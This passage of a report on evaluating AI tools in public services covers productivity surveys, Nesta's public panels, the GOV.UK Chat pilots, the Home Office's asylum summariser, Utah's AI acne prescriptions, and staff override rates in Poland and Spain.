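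Self-reports have risen much further than these estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

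Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the productivity gain at Anthropic using an economic model and the amount of code its staff produce. Code output per person had risen eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the simplest version of the model gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 times to allow for lower-value code. The median answer in Anthropic's own staff survey was four times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and longer code is not always better. Kwa attributes the mistake in the 2025 trial partly to the programmers' inexperience with AI.

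People willing to work without AI for comparison are becoming hard to find. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November pilot that avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants a newer or an older model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. The pilot measures the improvement between models, but not the gain over working without AI.

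Users today are probably right that AI makes programming faster, but they may still overestimate how much. An approver who needs a figure for time saved in a public service should therefore ask for measured times from a comparison group and a check on quality.

### Panels of the public

AI systems often affect people who do not use them. A family may never see the software that summarises a social worker's visit, but an error in the notes could affect their care. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has developed the AI Social Readiness process to find out whether the public accepts a particular tool in a particular service.

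In Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process*, an independent expert first assesses an AI tool's risks, using sources such as pilot evaluations and the developer's documentation. This assessment determines what goes into a set of short videos. Small groups watch the videos, discuss them with a facilitator and answer questions. The method, called deliberative polling, tracks how opinions change as people learn. The results go onto an advisory label for officials, who should read it alongside technical evaluations.

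Two tools went through the process in 2025. The first was Consult, a government tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), a recruitment agency found 144 adults who broadly reflected the UK population, although a quarter lived in north-east England and only 3% in the south-east. They received £70 or £90 for a session of about three and a half hours. The developer reviewed the scripts of the videos about its own tool, as did an AI expert and Nesta's staff.

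The second tool was Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports the views of 101 members of the public and, separately, 36 people who receive social care. The table compares the two public panels. The 60% figure for Consult comes from Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*.

| Participants' answers | Consult | Magic Notes |
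|---|---|---|
| Positive about public services using the tool | 60% | 83% |
| The tool will benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 74% |
| Human oversight is among the three most important safeguards | 85% | 89% |

Besides ratings like these, the label describes what participants liked, what worried them and what they wanted changed. The Consult panel asked for stronger protection against people who might manipulate the model, better information about its environmental impact, and tests of alternatives to OpenAI's model. It also wanted officials to record why they accepted or rejected a theme, and to tell the public about the AI.

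For Magic Notes, participants wanted social workers to get consent each time and to have a plan for people who refuse. They also asked for spot checks by managers, repeated training, and a role for care users in testing. Inaccuracy worried them most, partly because they expected busy staff to stop reading the summaries closely. One participant asked of overworked social workers, "are they actually going to check the notes?"

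Beam, which makes Magic Notes, replied that each part of a summary links to the original recording and transcript. The links make checking easier, but they do not show how often social workers follow them. The panel could identify the risk of over-reliance but not measure it.

Nesta says both developers accepted all the recommendations. In some of its replies, though, Beam committed only to exploring an idea, so an approver would still have to check what changed. Several groups complained that Nesta had consulted them too late, since more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes.

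Nesta found no statistically significant differences between care users' poll answers and those of the general public, but the sample included only 36 care users, so this is weak evidence that the two groups agree. For example, 75% of care users felt positive about the tool, compared with 83% of the public, and the true gap could be as large as about 24 percentage points. In discussion, care users more often pointed out mistakes in existing handwritten notes, which the ratings did not capture.

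A tool needs a new assessment if its developer removes the step in which staff verify the output, or extends the tool to recommendations about care. The listed examples do not include staff gradually ceasing to check the output, so a label could remain formally valid after the safeguard that participants valued most had stopped working.

### Why trust rose during the sessions

The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% before the Consult sessions to 45% afterwards. In the Magic Notes sessions, which included the care users, it rose from 46% to 58%. Nesta presents these increases as a benefit of the process, and they may well be. People who knew little about AI in public services learned what a tool does and which safeguards exist, so some may have dropped fears that did not apply.

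The same result makes it harder to interpret panel approval as evidence about a tool. Participants spent an afternoon with friendly facilitators and carefully made videos, and they felt listened to. Any of these could raise trust even if the tool were poor. Staff from both developers also sat on the project's advisory group. None of this means that Nesta steered the answers, and the much less favourable verdict on Consult suggests that panels do not approve every tool equally.

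Nesta could test whether participants are responding to the tool itself by showing some groups one with a serious, documented fault. If approval fell sharply, an approver could have more confidence in a favourable label. If trust rose as much as usual, the increase would reflect the experience of taking part.

Panels' judgments also depend on the evidence they receive. Participants gave considerable weight to pilot results in which 93% of social workers valued Magic Notes and wanted to keep it. That figure measures user satisfaction, so a panel's approval based on it adds no independent evidence that the notes are accurate.

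Finally, an informed panel's approval suggests what the public might accept after a similar explanation and on the conditions the panel set. It does not represent the views of people who never saw the videos. The 83% approval also depended on spot checks, so it does not show support for a council that skips them.

### What the wider public thinks

An organisation needs an ordinary representative survey to learn the views of people who have not sat on a panel. Nesta and the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,050 UK adults, weighting the sample to match the population. Nesta reported that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. The two panels started at 34% and 46%, so their members do not seem to have been unusually trusting at the outset.

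*Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* (Peach) reports Nesta polling in which 41% of people viewed AI in the public sector as "dangerous or unproven" and 29% viewed it as transformative. An earlier UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) found that concern had grown about every use of AI it covered, and that half the public did not feel represented in decisions about AI.

General survey questions about AI are a poor guide to whether people will accept a specific system. The gap between people's worries about AI in general and their worries about Consult suggests that someone who opposes AI in benefit decisions may be happy for it to sort consultation responses.

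### What trust surveys can contribute

Trust is worth measuring partly because people may avoid a tool they distrust, even if it works well. Favourable attitudes can affect use too, and the METR programmers most convinced of AI's value refused to work without it. In the Consult sessions, some participants thought telling the public about the AI might discourage people from responding to consultations. A survey could reveal such a problem before launch, when the organisation can still change the tool or offer another way to take part.

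But distrust does not always stop people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite widespread worries about privacy and trust. Surveys predict avoidance better if they cover the actual tool and whether respondents would use it, but they cannot predict much where people have no alternative.

Public acceptance also matters for its own sake, because people have a reasonable claim to a say in how the state handles their cases, even if the software is accurate. In Nesta's polling, 77% of UK adults thought it important or essential to consult the public before introducing an AI tool in social care. Asylum applicants have a particularly strong claim, because they cannot take their case to another ministry.

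A trust survey can't prove that a system is safe, because respondents seldom know how often it is wrong. An approver should compare trust and distrust scores with the results of a test with planted errors. If the tool performs well but few people trust it, the organisation should find out why and may need to offer a choice. If social workers trust it highly but miss half the planted errors, their trust is a risk because it may lead them to accept wrong outputs.

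## Silent trials and pilots in working services

Surveys and experiments can show a good deal about an AI system without using it on real cases, but an organisation has to run the system in the actual service to find out how well it works there. It can limit the risk by doing this in steps. In a silent trial, the system processes live cases, but the people who decide them do not see its output. In a pilot, some users work with the output while evaluators measure the effects. A wider release then extends the system to all users.

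| Step | Who sees the output | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Evaluators only | Accuracy on current cases, faults in the data feed, the volume of output | Whether users understand the output or catch its errors |
| Pilot | Some users | Changes in speed, decisions and working habits, compared with people who lack the tool | Rare harms, and how people behave once the tool is routine |
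| Wider release | All users | Rare failures, differences between places and groups, a gradual decline in checking | What would have happened without the system, if no comparison group remains |

A step counts as a test only if the organisation is prepared to stop after it, as Amsterdam did after piloting a welfare-fraud model.

### A silent trial in a children's hospital

Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. Some of them have an obstruction that may need surgery, while others recover without treatment. A model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto predicted obstruction from ultrasound images, with an AUC of 0.90 during development. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

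In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report running the model on new patients while hiding its predictions from the doctors. Its AUC fell to 0.50. The new patients differed from the old ones in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the format of the images had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data.

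A pilot would probably have exposed the same fault, but only after doctors had seen some worthless predictions. Testing on old data would have missed it, because the fault came from differences between the old data and the new.

A silent trial needs a way to establish the right answer. A hospital can often check the system's output against a later diagnosis, but no later event reveals what a summary of an asylum interview left out, so a specialist has to read the transcript and look for gaps.

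*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found that published trials overwhelmingly report the AUC and similar measures of technical performance. Far fewer check the predictions against what clinicians established about the patient at the time, and the trials focus less on how people would work with the system.

Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a silent trial has no users. The trial can estimate the system's error rate, and the decisions staff make without the tool give a baseline for their own errors, but it cannot show how many wrong or right outputs reviewers would reject. A team can prepare to test this by saving the system's real errors from the silent trial and including them in an experiment with reviewers, so that it does not have to guess what the system's mistakes will look like.

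### GOV.UK Chat's first users

A strict silent trial of a public chatbot is impossible because the chatbot has no cases to handle until somebody asks it a question. The nearest equivalent is to run it on questions that people have already sent to a helpline or typed into a search box. The Government Digital Service (GDS) instead gradually admitted users to its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using only the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website.

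*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2024) describes testing a chatbot in five phases of about two weeks each. Only government staff used it in the first three, and some of them tried hard to make it misbehave. A dozen users tested it next, and GDS then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. Of the 157 who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

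GDS did not consider these ratings sufficient. Experts checked a sample of answers and found that they were not accurate enough for a government site. In a few cases the chatbot presented false information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

The pilot also found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. A laboratory test with an unbranded chatbot would have missed this problem, because users would have had less reason to trust the chatbot even though it was just as accurate.

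In replies to readers, Government Digital Service said it had not compared the chatbot with ordinary search, because its existing measures of satisfaction with search were unsuitable. A 70% rating could therefore have been better or worse than ordinary search would have received.

### Two public pilots

GDS then ran two public pilots. Together they were the government's biggest public test of generative AI up to then, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the second, in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks.

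The team studied the web pilot in six ways:

- 99 remote usability tests, each with five timed tasks;
- diaries that 15 people kept for a week, with 30 hours of video interviews and observation;
- 576 survey responses, together with the 2,135 questions those people had asked the chatbot;
- expert scoring of 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers;
- the paths of 4,764 user journeys;
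- close reading of 29 conversations.

In the app pilot, the team focused on what had changed. It analysed how all 641 people used the chatbot, checked the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope, observed 12 users and collected 45 survey responses. Another 144 participants judged answers delivered at four speeds and in three formats.

Combining logs with observation works well, because the logs record what people typed and where they gave up, and observation can help explain why. The app pilot had a narrower range of users, however, because GDS distributed the test version through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps. People with Android phones or no smartphone could not take part.

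In the pilots, some web users phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, so they received no answer. GDS therefore enabled the chatbot to ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. This is a sensible response to the problem the Oxford medical trial exposed, where people left out important details and the chatbot often answered anyway.

Users also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful responses, and all failed. If later attempts are similar, fewer than about 0.6% should succeed. More skilled attackers might do better, so GDS also had specialists try to break the system.

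### What the accuracy score covers

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, so the 10% that fail are not all false statements. Many of the failures answer only part of the question.

An incomplete answer can still do harm, especially when it leaves out a deadline or a condition for receiving a benefit. An approver would need to know how many of the failures could lead someone to lose money or miss an entitlement, but the published average does not separate these from trivial gaps.

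The chatbot also declines some questions. GDS says it answers 88% of questions within scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the same questions, about 79 in every 100 receive an accurate answer, 9 receive one that isn't accurate and 12 receive none. Declining to answer may be safer than guessing, but it leaves the person to search the website or phone someone.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out separate testing criteria for factual accuracy and factual completeness, as well as criteria for relevance, reliability, faithfulness to the retrieved guidance and risk to the government's reputation. Subject experts score some answers and language models score others. Automated monitoring of live conversations flags possible problems for people to review.

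All of these criteria assess the chatbot's text, and none measures whether a reader understands it or knows what to do next. A grandmother could receive a perfect answer about Guardian's Allowance and still think the conversation counted as her claim.

The 99 usability tests may contain evidence on this point, since they produced up to 495 attempts at timed tasks, but the March 2026 summary includes no success rate. According to the summary, participants said the answers helped them decide what to do next, which is encouraging but does not show that they decided correctly.

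### Ratings from 45 people

In the same announcement, the Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users who answered a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages appear to come from the 45 responses to the app survey, since 33 of 45 is 73% and 29 of 45 is 64%.

Because so few people responded, the 95% interval is about 59% to 84% for the first figure and about 50% to 77% for the second. Only 7% of the app pilot's users replied, and they may have liked the chatbot more or less than the others did. The web pilot's 576 survey responses would support a much more precise estimate, but the announcement includes no overall usefulness or satisfaction score from them.

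The ratings are also very close to those from 2023, although the chatbot had become considerably more accurate. The surveys are too small and the groups too different to prove that accuracy has no effect on satisfaction. But they give no sign that users notice an improvement of this size, so users might also fail to notice if the chatbot became less accurate.

GDS has tried to address the misplaced confidence it found in 2023. New users of the app see three short messages, one of which encourages them to double-check answers, and each answer links to the guidance it draws on. Users told researchers they appreciated these features, but this does not show whether they open the links. GDS could use the app's logs to find out, and publish the share of answers after which users visited the source page.

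### A launch without publicity

On 26 March 2026, GDS made the chatbot available to everyone with the GOV.UK app but did not advertise it. This soft launch effectively added a step between the pilot and the full release, letting the team watch ordinary use before attracting large numbers of users. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS said performance had stayed at the level of the recent pilot.

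People in the soft launch averaged about two questions each over seven weeks, compared with about four in the four-week app pilot. Volunteers who install a test version of an app are probably more curious than people who come across a chatbot while looking for a tax form. Use may therefore be lower after launch than in a pilot, even when accuracy stays the same.

At the May launch the chatbot was available only in the app, but GDS planned to start testing versions for the main website later in 2026. Moving it to the website would bring in people who do not own a smartphone, some of whom will have less experience with AI tools than the app's users. The evidence from the app covers the quality of answers to similar questions but provides little information about how those people would understand the answers.

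### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office evaluation describes two tools that the department piloted in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises official information about conditions in an applicant's country of origin. Caseworkers may not decide a claim using either tool alone, and those who use Asylum Policy Search must open the full document.

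| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
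| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 54% |

These pilots used comparison groups, so their evidence is stronger than a survey that asks staff to guess how much time they saved. The tool cut the time needed to review a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while caseworkers wrote the decision.

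The estimates are rough. Each pilot took place in two units that the Home Office chose because they were available, and caseworkers timed themselves. With only 15 people in the comparison group at a time, a few unusually slow readers could have made the summariser look more useful than it was. The evaluation gives no margin of error for either saving.

The 23 minutes also exclude the time specialists spent checking every summary before the caseworkers saw it. To judge whether a summary is complete, a specialist has to know what is in the transcript. If checking takes as much time as the tool saves, a service saves no time overall unless it drops the check, and then it is no longer running the system that the pilot tested.

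Bot Mutiny cites government estimates that the two tools together save around an hour per case, which matches the sum of 23 and 37 minutes. But the pilots took place in different units, so neither measured what happens when the same caseworker uses both tools. The savings may well add up, since the tools help with different tasks. However, a caseworker who relies on summaries of both the interview and the country evidence could miss a fact left out of either one.

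### How confident the caseworkers were

The response rates matter because the Home Office surveyed small groups. It discarded the six replies from the summariser's second phase, so the published opinions come from the 26 people who replied after the first phase. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries appear to be six of those 26 people, and the 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 11% to 42%.

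In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the Home Office knew about the tools' error rates. The minister, Norris, cited the 9% of summaries that specialists had removed and the 23% of users who lacked full confidence, though the second figure measures trust rather than errors.

In the same survey, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Of the 39 policy search users who replied, 79% were confident that its output accurately represented the source, and two people (5%) were not.

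The survey may also have picked up some real errors. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the summariser said it gave them incorrect information. If so, the specialists had let some errors through and caseworkers had caught at least a few. That would be modest evidence for human review, but nobody knows how many errors the caseworkers read without noticing.

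### Similar decisions, on a low baseline

Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar share were sound with and without each tool. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions they checked, so "similar" is hard to interpret. If they had checked 50 from each group and found about half sound, a difference of up to 20 percentage points could have arisen by chance.

The assumption that about half were satisfactory comes from *An inspection of asylum casework* by ICIBI, the inspectorate that monitors the Home Office. In the financial year that included the pilots, routine sampling rated 51% of asylum decisions satisfactory. Another 42% were unsatisfactory although the outcome was probably correct, and 7% were unsatisfactory and wrong.

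Inspectors also had doubts about the scores. For the 12 months to October 2025, they calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. If the scoring is this unreliable, a tool could make decisions somewhat better or worse without the pilot detecting it.

A decision may look sound despite an omission. If a caseworker never learns of a second arrest, the decision letter can still be clear, consistent and properly reasoned about the first. A quality reviewer would find the omission only by checking the transcript.

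The pilots were also too small to compare outcomes across all groups of applicants. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality in the summariser pilot, and recommended monitoring the rest after launch.

### Policy search in every unit

By July 2025, every asylum unit had the policy search tool. That month ICIBI surveyed 252 decision makers, and only 38% had used the tool. Inspectors concluded that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

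The survey also covered the AI tools that staff had used. Excluding "not applicable" answers, 52% agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information and 15% disagreed. Fewer (40%) agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed. These answers cover every AI tool the respondents had tried, so they are not directly comparable with the pilot's results, but they suggest that enthusiasm was more limited in the wider service than among the pilot's participants.

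Inspectors found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. They called this inappropriate, and the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said awareness of the approved tool was low because Copilot, which staff may use for other purposes, arrived at the same time. Neither pilot could have revealed this use, because a pilot tests one tool in isolation, while staff in a live service can use any tool they have access to.

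In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that caseworkers had received comprehensive training on policy search and that there was no standard operating procedure for using it. In a separate answer, Norris said that specialists were still testing the tool and that the system logged every question for later audit. By August, a new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

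### The summariser without its screen

The summariser followed in April 2026, apparently without the specialists who had screened every summary in the pilot. Norris told Parliament how the ministry would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, but did not mention screening them before use.

Specialists do check some summaries afterwards. Illingworth reports that of the 203 they sampled, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Any summary that failed or that a specialist flagged went to a second review, where 30 of the 56 failed again.

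The failure rate for the whole sample is therefore 22% if every summary that failed the first review counts, or 15% if only those that failed twice count. In the pilot, caseworkers received no summaries that the specialists had judged faulty. In live use, if the sample is representative, perhaps 15 to 22 of every 100 summaries they receive would fail the specialists' review.

The wider release therefore added users and removed a safeguard at the same time, a combination the pilot did not test. The pilot may even have prepared its participants badly, because after weeks of screened summaries a caseworker would think the tool more reliable than it is. Similarly, the radiologists who followed wrong advice about breast images had first seen the system get ten suggestions right.

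The ministry's routine quality checks establish whether a caseworker considered all the documents in a claim, but Illingworth points out that they do not cover the summary. A caseworker could pass them by skimming the transcript after reading a fluent but possibly inaccurate summary of it.

The remaining safeguard depends on decision makers who are often new and short of time, which makes skimming more likely. ICIBI found that 84% of the decision makers it surveyed thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025. Decision makers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job.

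In a properly designed next step, the ministry could have sent screened summaries to some units and unscreened ones to others, then compared how many omissions reached the final decisions. It could also have added a few summaries with known gaps, as long as a specialist corrected the record before anyone decided the claim. Either design would have tested the caseworkers before the whole service depended on them.

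### Has the rollout made decisions faster?

The Open Rights Group has tried to test the promised efficiency against national figures. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the group's analysis found about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and a 29% rise in the average time from interview to decision.

These figures show no visible speed-up, but that does not mean the tool slowed anyone down. Bot Mutiny reports that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June 2026, so there may have been fewer cases to decide. The remaining cases may also have been older or harder, and staffing and policy changed over the same period.

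Ministers could not credit the summariser with reducing the backlog, because once every caseworker has it, a comparison between years mixes its effect with the effects of everything else that has changed. The pilot evaluation recommended a full evaluation after deployment. In October 2026, the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout.

The system under evaluation may soon change again. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED describes the tools as running on GPT-4, while the Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o. If the Home Office has to switch models, both the pilot's 9% and the later sampling results will come from a tool that caseworkers no longer use.

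### The legal opinion

In March 2026, the Open Rights Group published *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process*, an 84-page opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion assesses the two tools against ordinary public law and the government's own AI Playbook, and concludes that aspects of their use are likely to be unlawful.

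Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out the main arguments, one of which concerns fairness to applicants. The barristers argue that because a wrong refusal can have grave consequences, applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and to receive the summary. Showing them the summary would also add a check that does not depend on the caseworker's workload.

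A caseworker must consider all the relevant evidence, and a refusal can be unlawful if it rests on an important factual error. The barristers also see a significant risk that a caseworker who relies on a summary will overlook part of the applicant's account.

They also cite the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 court case, which requires a public authority to make reasonable inquiries before making a decision. In their view, the Home Office may have had to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions, the risk of discrimination, and whether a method without AI could save as much time.

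Data protection law also gives applicants rights over the accuracy of the summaries, which contain sensitive information about matters such as religion, politics and sexual orientation. Equality law requires public authorities to consider how a policy affects different groups, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they have done so while the equality assessments remain unpublished.

### The government's answers

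The government's main reply is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, as Norris told Parliament. If they always do so carefully, the argument that they will overlook evidence is much weaker.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' output against the original source. Even a caseworker who reads the whole transcript may not compare it with the summary, and may then write the decision from the summary because it is shorter and easier to consult. Alsherif and Deen add that the tools shape what a person sees before making the decision, so a human signature at the end is not a sufficient safeguard.

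Norris said that the ministry had carried out equality and data protection assessments before the pilots and would publish updated equality assessments once the summariser was fully operational. Norris also said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods. These are substantial answers to the charge that nobody looked into the risks, but they do not show how caseworkers handle faulty summaries.

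The government has not changed its position on what it tells applicants. Norris said in April that it had never given them details of its processes or tools, and that the use of AI had not changed this.

A campaigning organisation paid for the legal opinion, and a court could disagree with it. The pilots are most relevant to the argument about reasonable inquiries. The ministry can point to comparison groups, checks by specialists and a published evaluation. Its critics can reply that the evaluation called for fixing known limitations before a full rollout and gathering more evidence afterwards. The fairness argument depends less on the pilots, since an applicant could claim a right to see the summary even if its error rate were low.

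Outsiders have had limited success getting more evidence. In June 2026, the information regulator decided that the Home Office could withhold material about the pilots' evaluation because it related to policy formulation and others had supplied it in confidence (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny, the regulator was separately investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the Open Rights Group how it had trained staff and how they used the tools.

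### Prescriptions in Utah

The US state of Utah is withdrawing human checks more gradually. In a pilot that began there on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to the doctor. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

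For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

Restricting the system to skin treatments limits the harm any one error can do, and the early approvals protect the first patients while the doctors learn what the system gets wrong. If it often misreads descriptions of symptoms or recommends unsuitable strengths, 100 cases should be enough to reveal the problem, because a fault that affects one patient in 20 would almost certainly appear among them.

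A small trial can miss rare faults. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for a usability test in which nobody fails. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500.

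These limits assume that the doctors notice every error. If they miss half, a clean record over 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. Doctors who approve a long run of sensible prescriptions may start to check less carefully, and the record would then look better because they were missing more errors. Planting a few unsuitable prescriptions among those awaiting approval would show how carefully the doctors were checking, but it would need a safeguard to stop any from reaching a patient.

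The first 100 patients may also include very few from some groups. If only ten have a particular skin condition and all ten receive suitable prescriptions, the error rate for that condition could still be as high as 26%. Some harms also take time to appear. A doctor can confirm that a treatment looks appropriate on the day, but it may irritate the patient's skin weeks later, so the people running the pilot need to follow patients up before counting their cases as successes.

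Until the 100th patient, a doctor can stop a bad prescription. After that, the patient may have started the treatment before anyone reviews the prescription, so the review mainly protects later patients. Once weekly sampling begins, doctors do not review most prescriptions. The first stage therefore tests the AI together with a doctor, while the final stage depends on the AI and on patients noticing that something is wrong.

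A pilot should not expand just because it has reached a set number of patients. Those responsible for it need to decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion. If doctors correct five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such errors is probably between 2% and 11%. That might be tolerable if all five corrections changed the strength of a cream, but not if the system had overlooked five known allergies.

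## Records of human review after launch

Approvers usually assume that staff will step in when a system gets something wrong. After launch, the organisation can start to test that assumption by tracking the override rate, which is how often staff change or reject the system's outputs. The longest records come from simple scoring tools that public bodies adopted years before language models. Staff in Poland and Spain accepted nearly everything these tools produced. A low override rate does not by itself show that human review failed, although it probably did fail in Poland.

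### Polish job centres

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The program took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. It put about a third of people in the third profile, which made them ineligible for most kinds of help, and they could not appeal.

Counsellors could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. Readers of an override rate therefore need to know whether it is the share of cases changed or the share of counsellors who have ever made a change.

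Accepting the profile took no effort. To change it, a counsellor had to type a justification and was shown an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Each counsellor handled an average of 234 unemployed people. In December 2014, interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average, which left about 20 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

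Counsellors accepted the profiles, but 44% of job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, so this acceptance was not a sign of trust. The Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

The 0.58% also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. The program listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors chose "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, which could affect the profile without counting as an override. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score, so even a recorded override could have cut someone off from help.

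Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. The study of the Polish program identifies four influences on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The short interviews and the on-screen warning fit this account well.

### Two Spanish risk tools

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer more. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) describes a version in which an officer recorded whether each of 35 risk indicators was present. The program rated the risk on a five-step scale, and the rating determined how much protection the woman received.

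The best-known figure is that officers kept the algorithm's rating in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, traces it to research from 2014. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' behaviour may have stayed the same, or the officials may have been repeating the old number.

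At the time of the audit, the rules let officers raise a rating but not lower it. An officer who thought a rating was too high had no way to record the disagreement, so the override rate counted only ratings that officers thought were too low.

A judicial review examined 98 cases in which a partner or former partner had killed a woman after a VioGén assessment. The tool had rated 55 of these women (56%) at negligible or low risk. About 87% of active cases in 2021 had one of those two ratings, so the women who were killed were less likely than others to have had either. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the ratings carried some information about risk. It does not show how well officers reviewed the ratings, because the record is the same whether an officer accepts a rating after careful thought or without any.

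The 95% figure also predates the current system. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the tool's effectiveness. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new protocol and a new platform, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. In March 2026, Madrid's regional government (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026) called for a review of the new risk assessments because three of the last four women killed in the region had low-risk ratings. Four deaths are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are good reason to check how officers handle low ratings.

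Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, which helps staff decide on leave and parole. About 100 of the 750 people who work with it are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information about the prisoner. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official told a journalist that the algorithm's result matches the validators' in at least 95% of cases, but there is no published count to support this figure.

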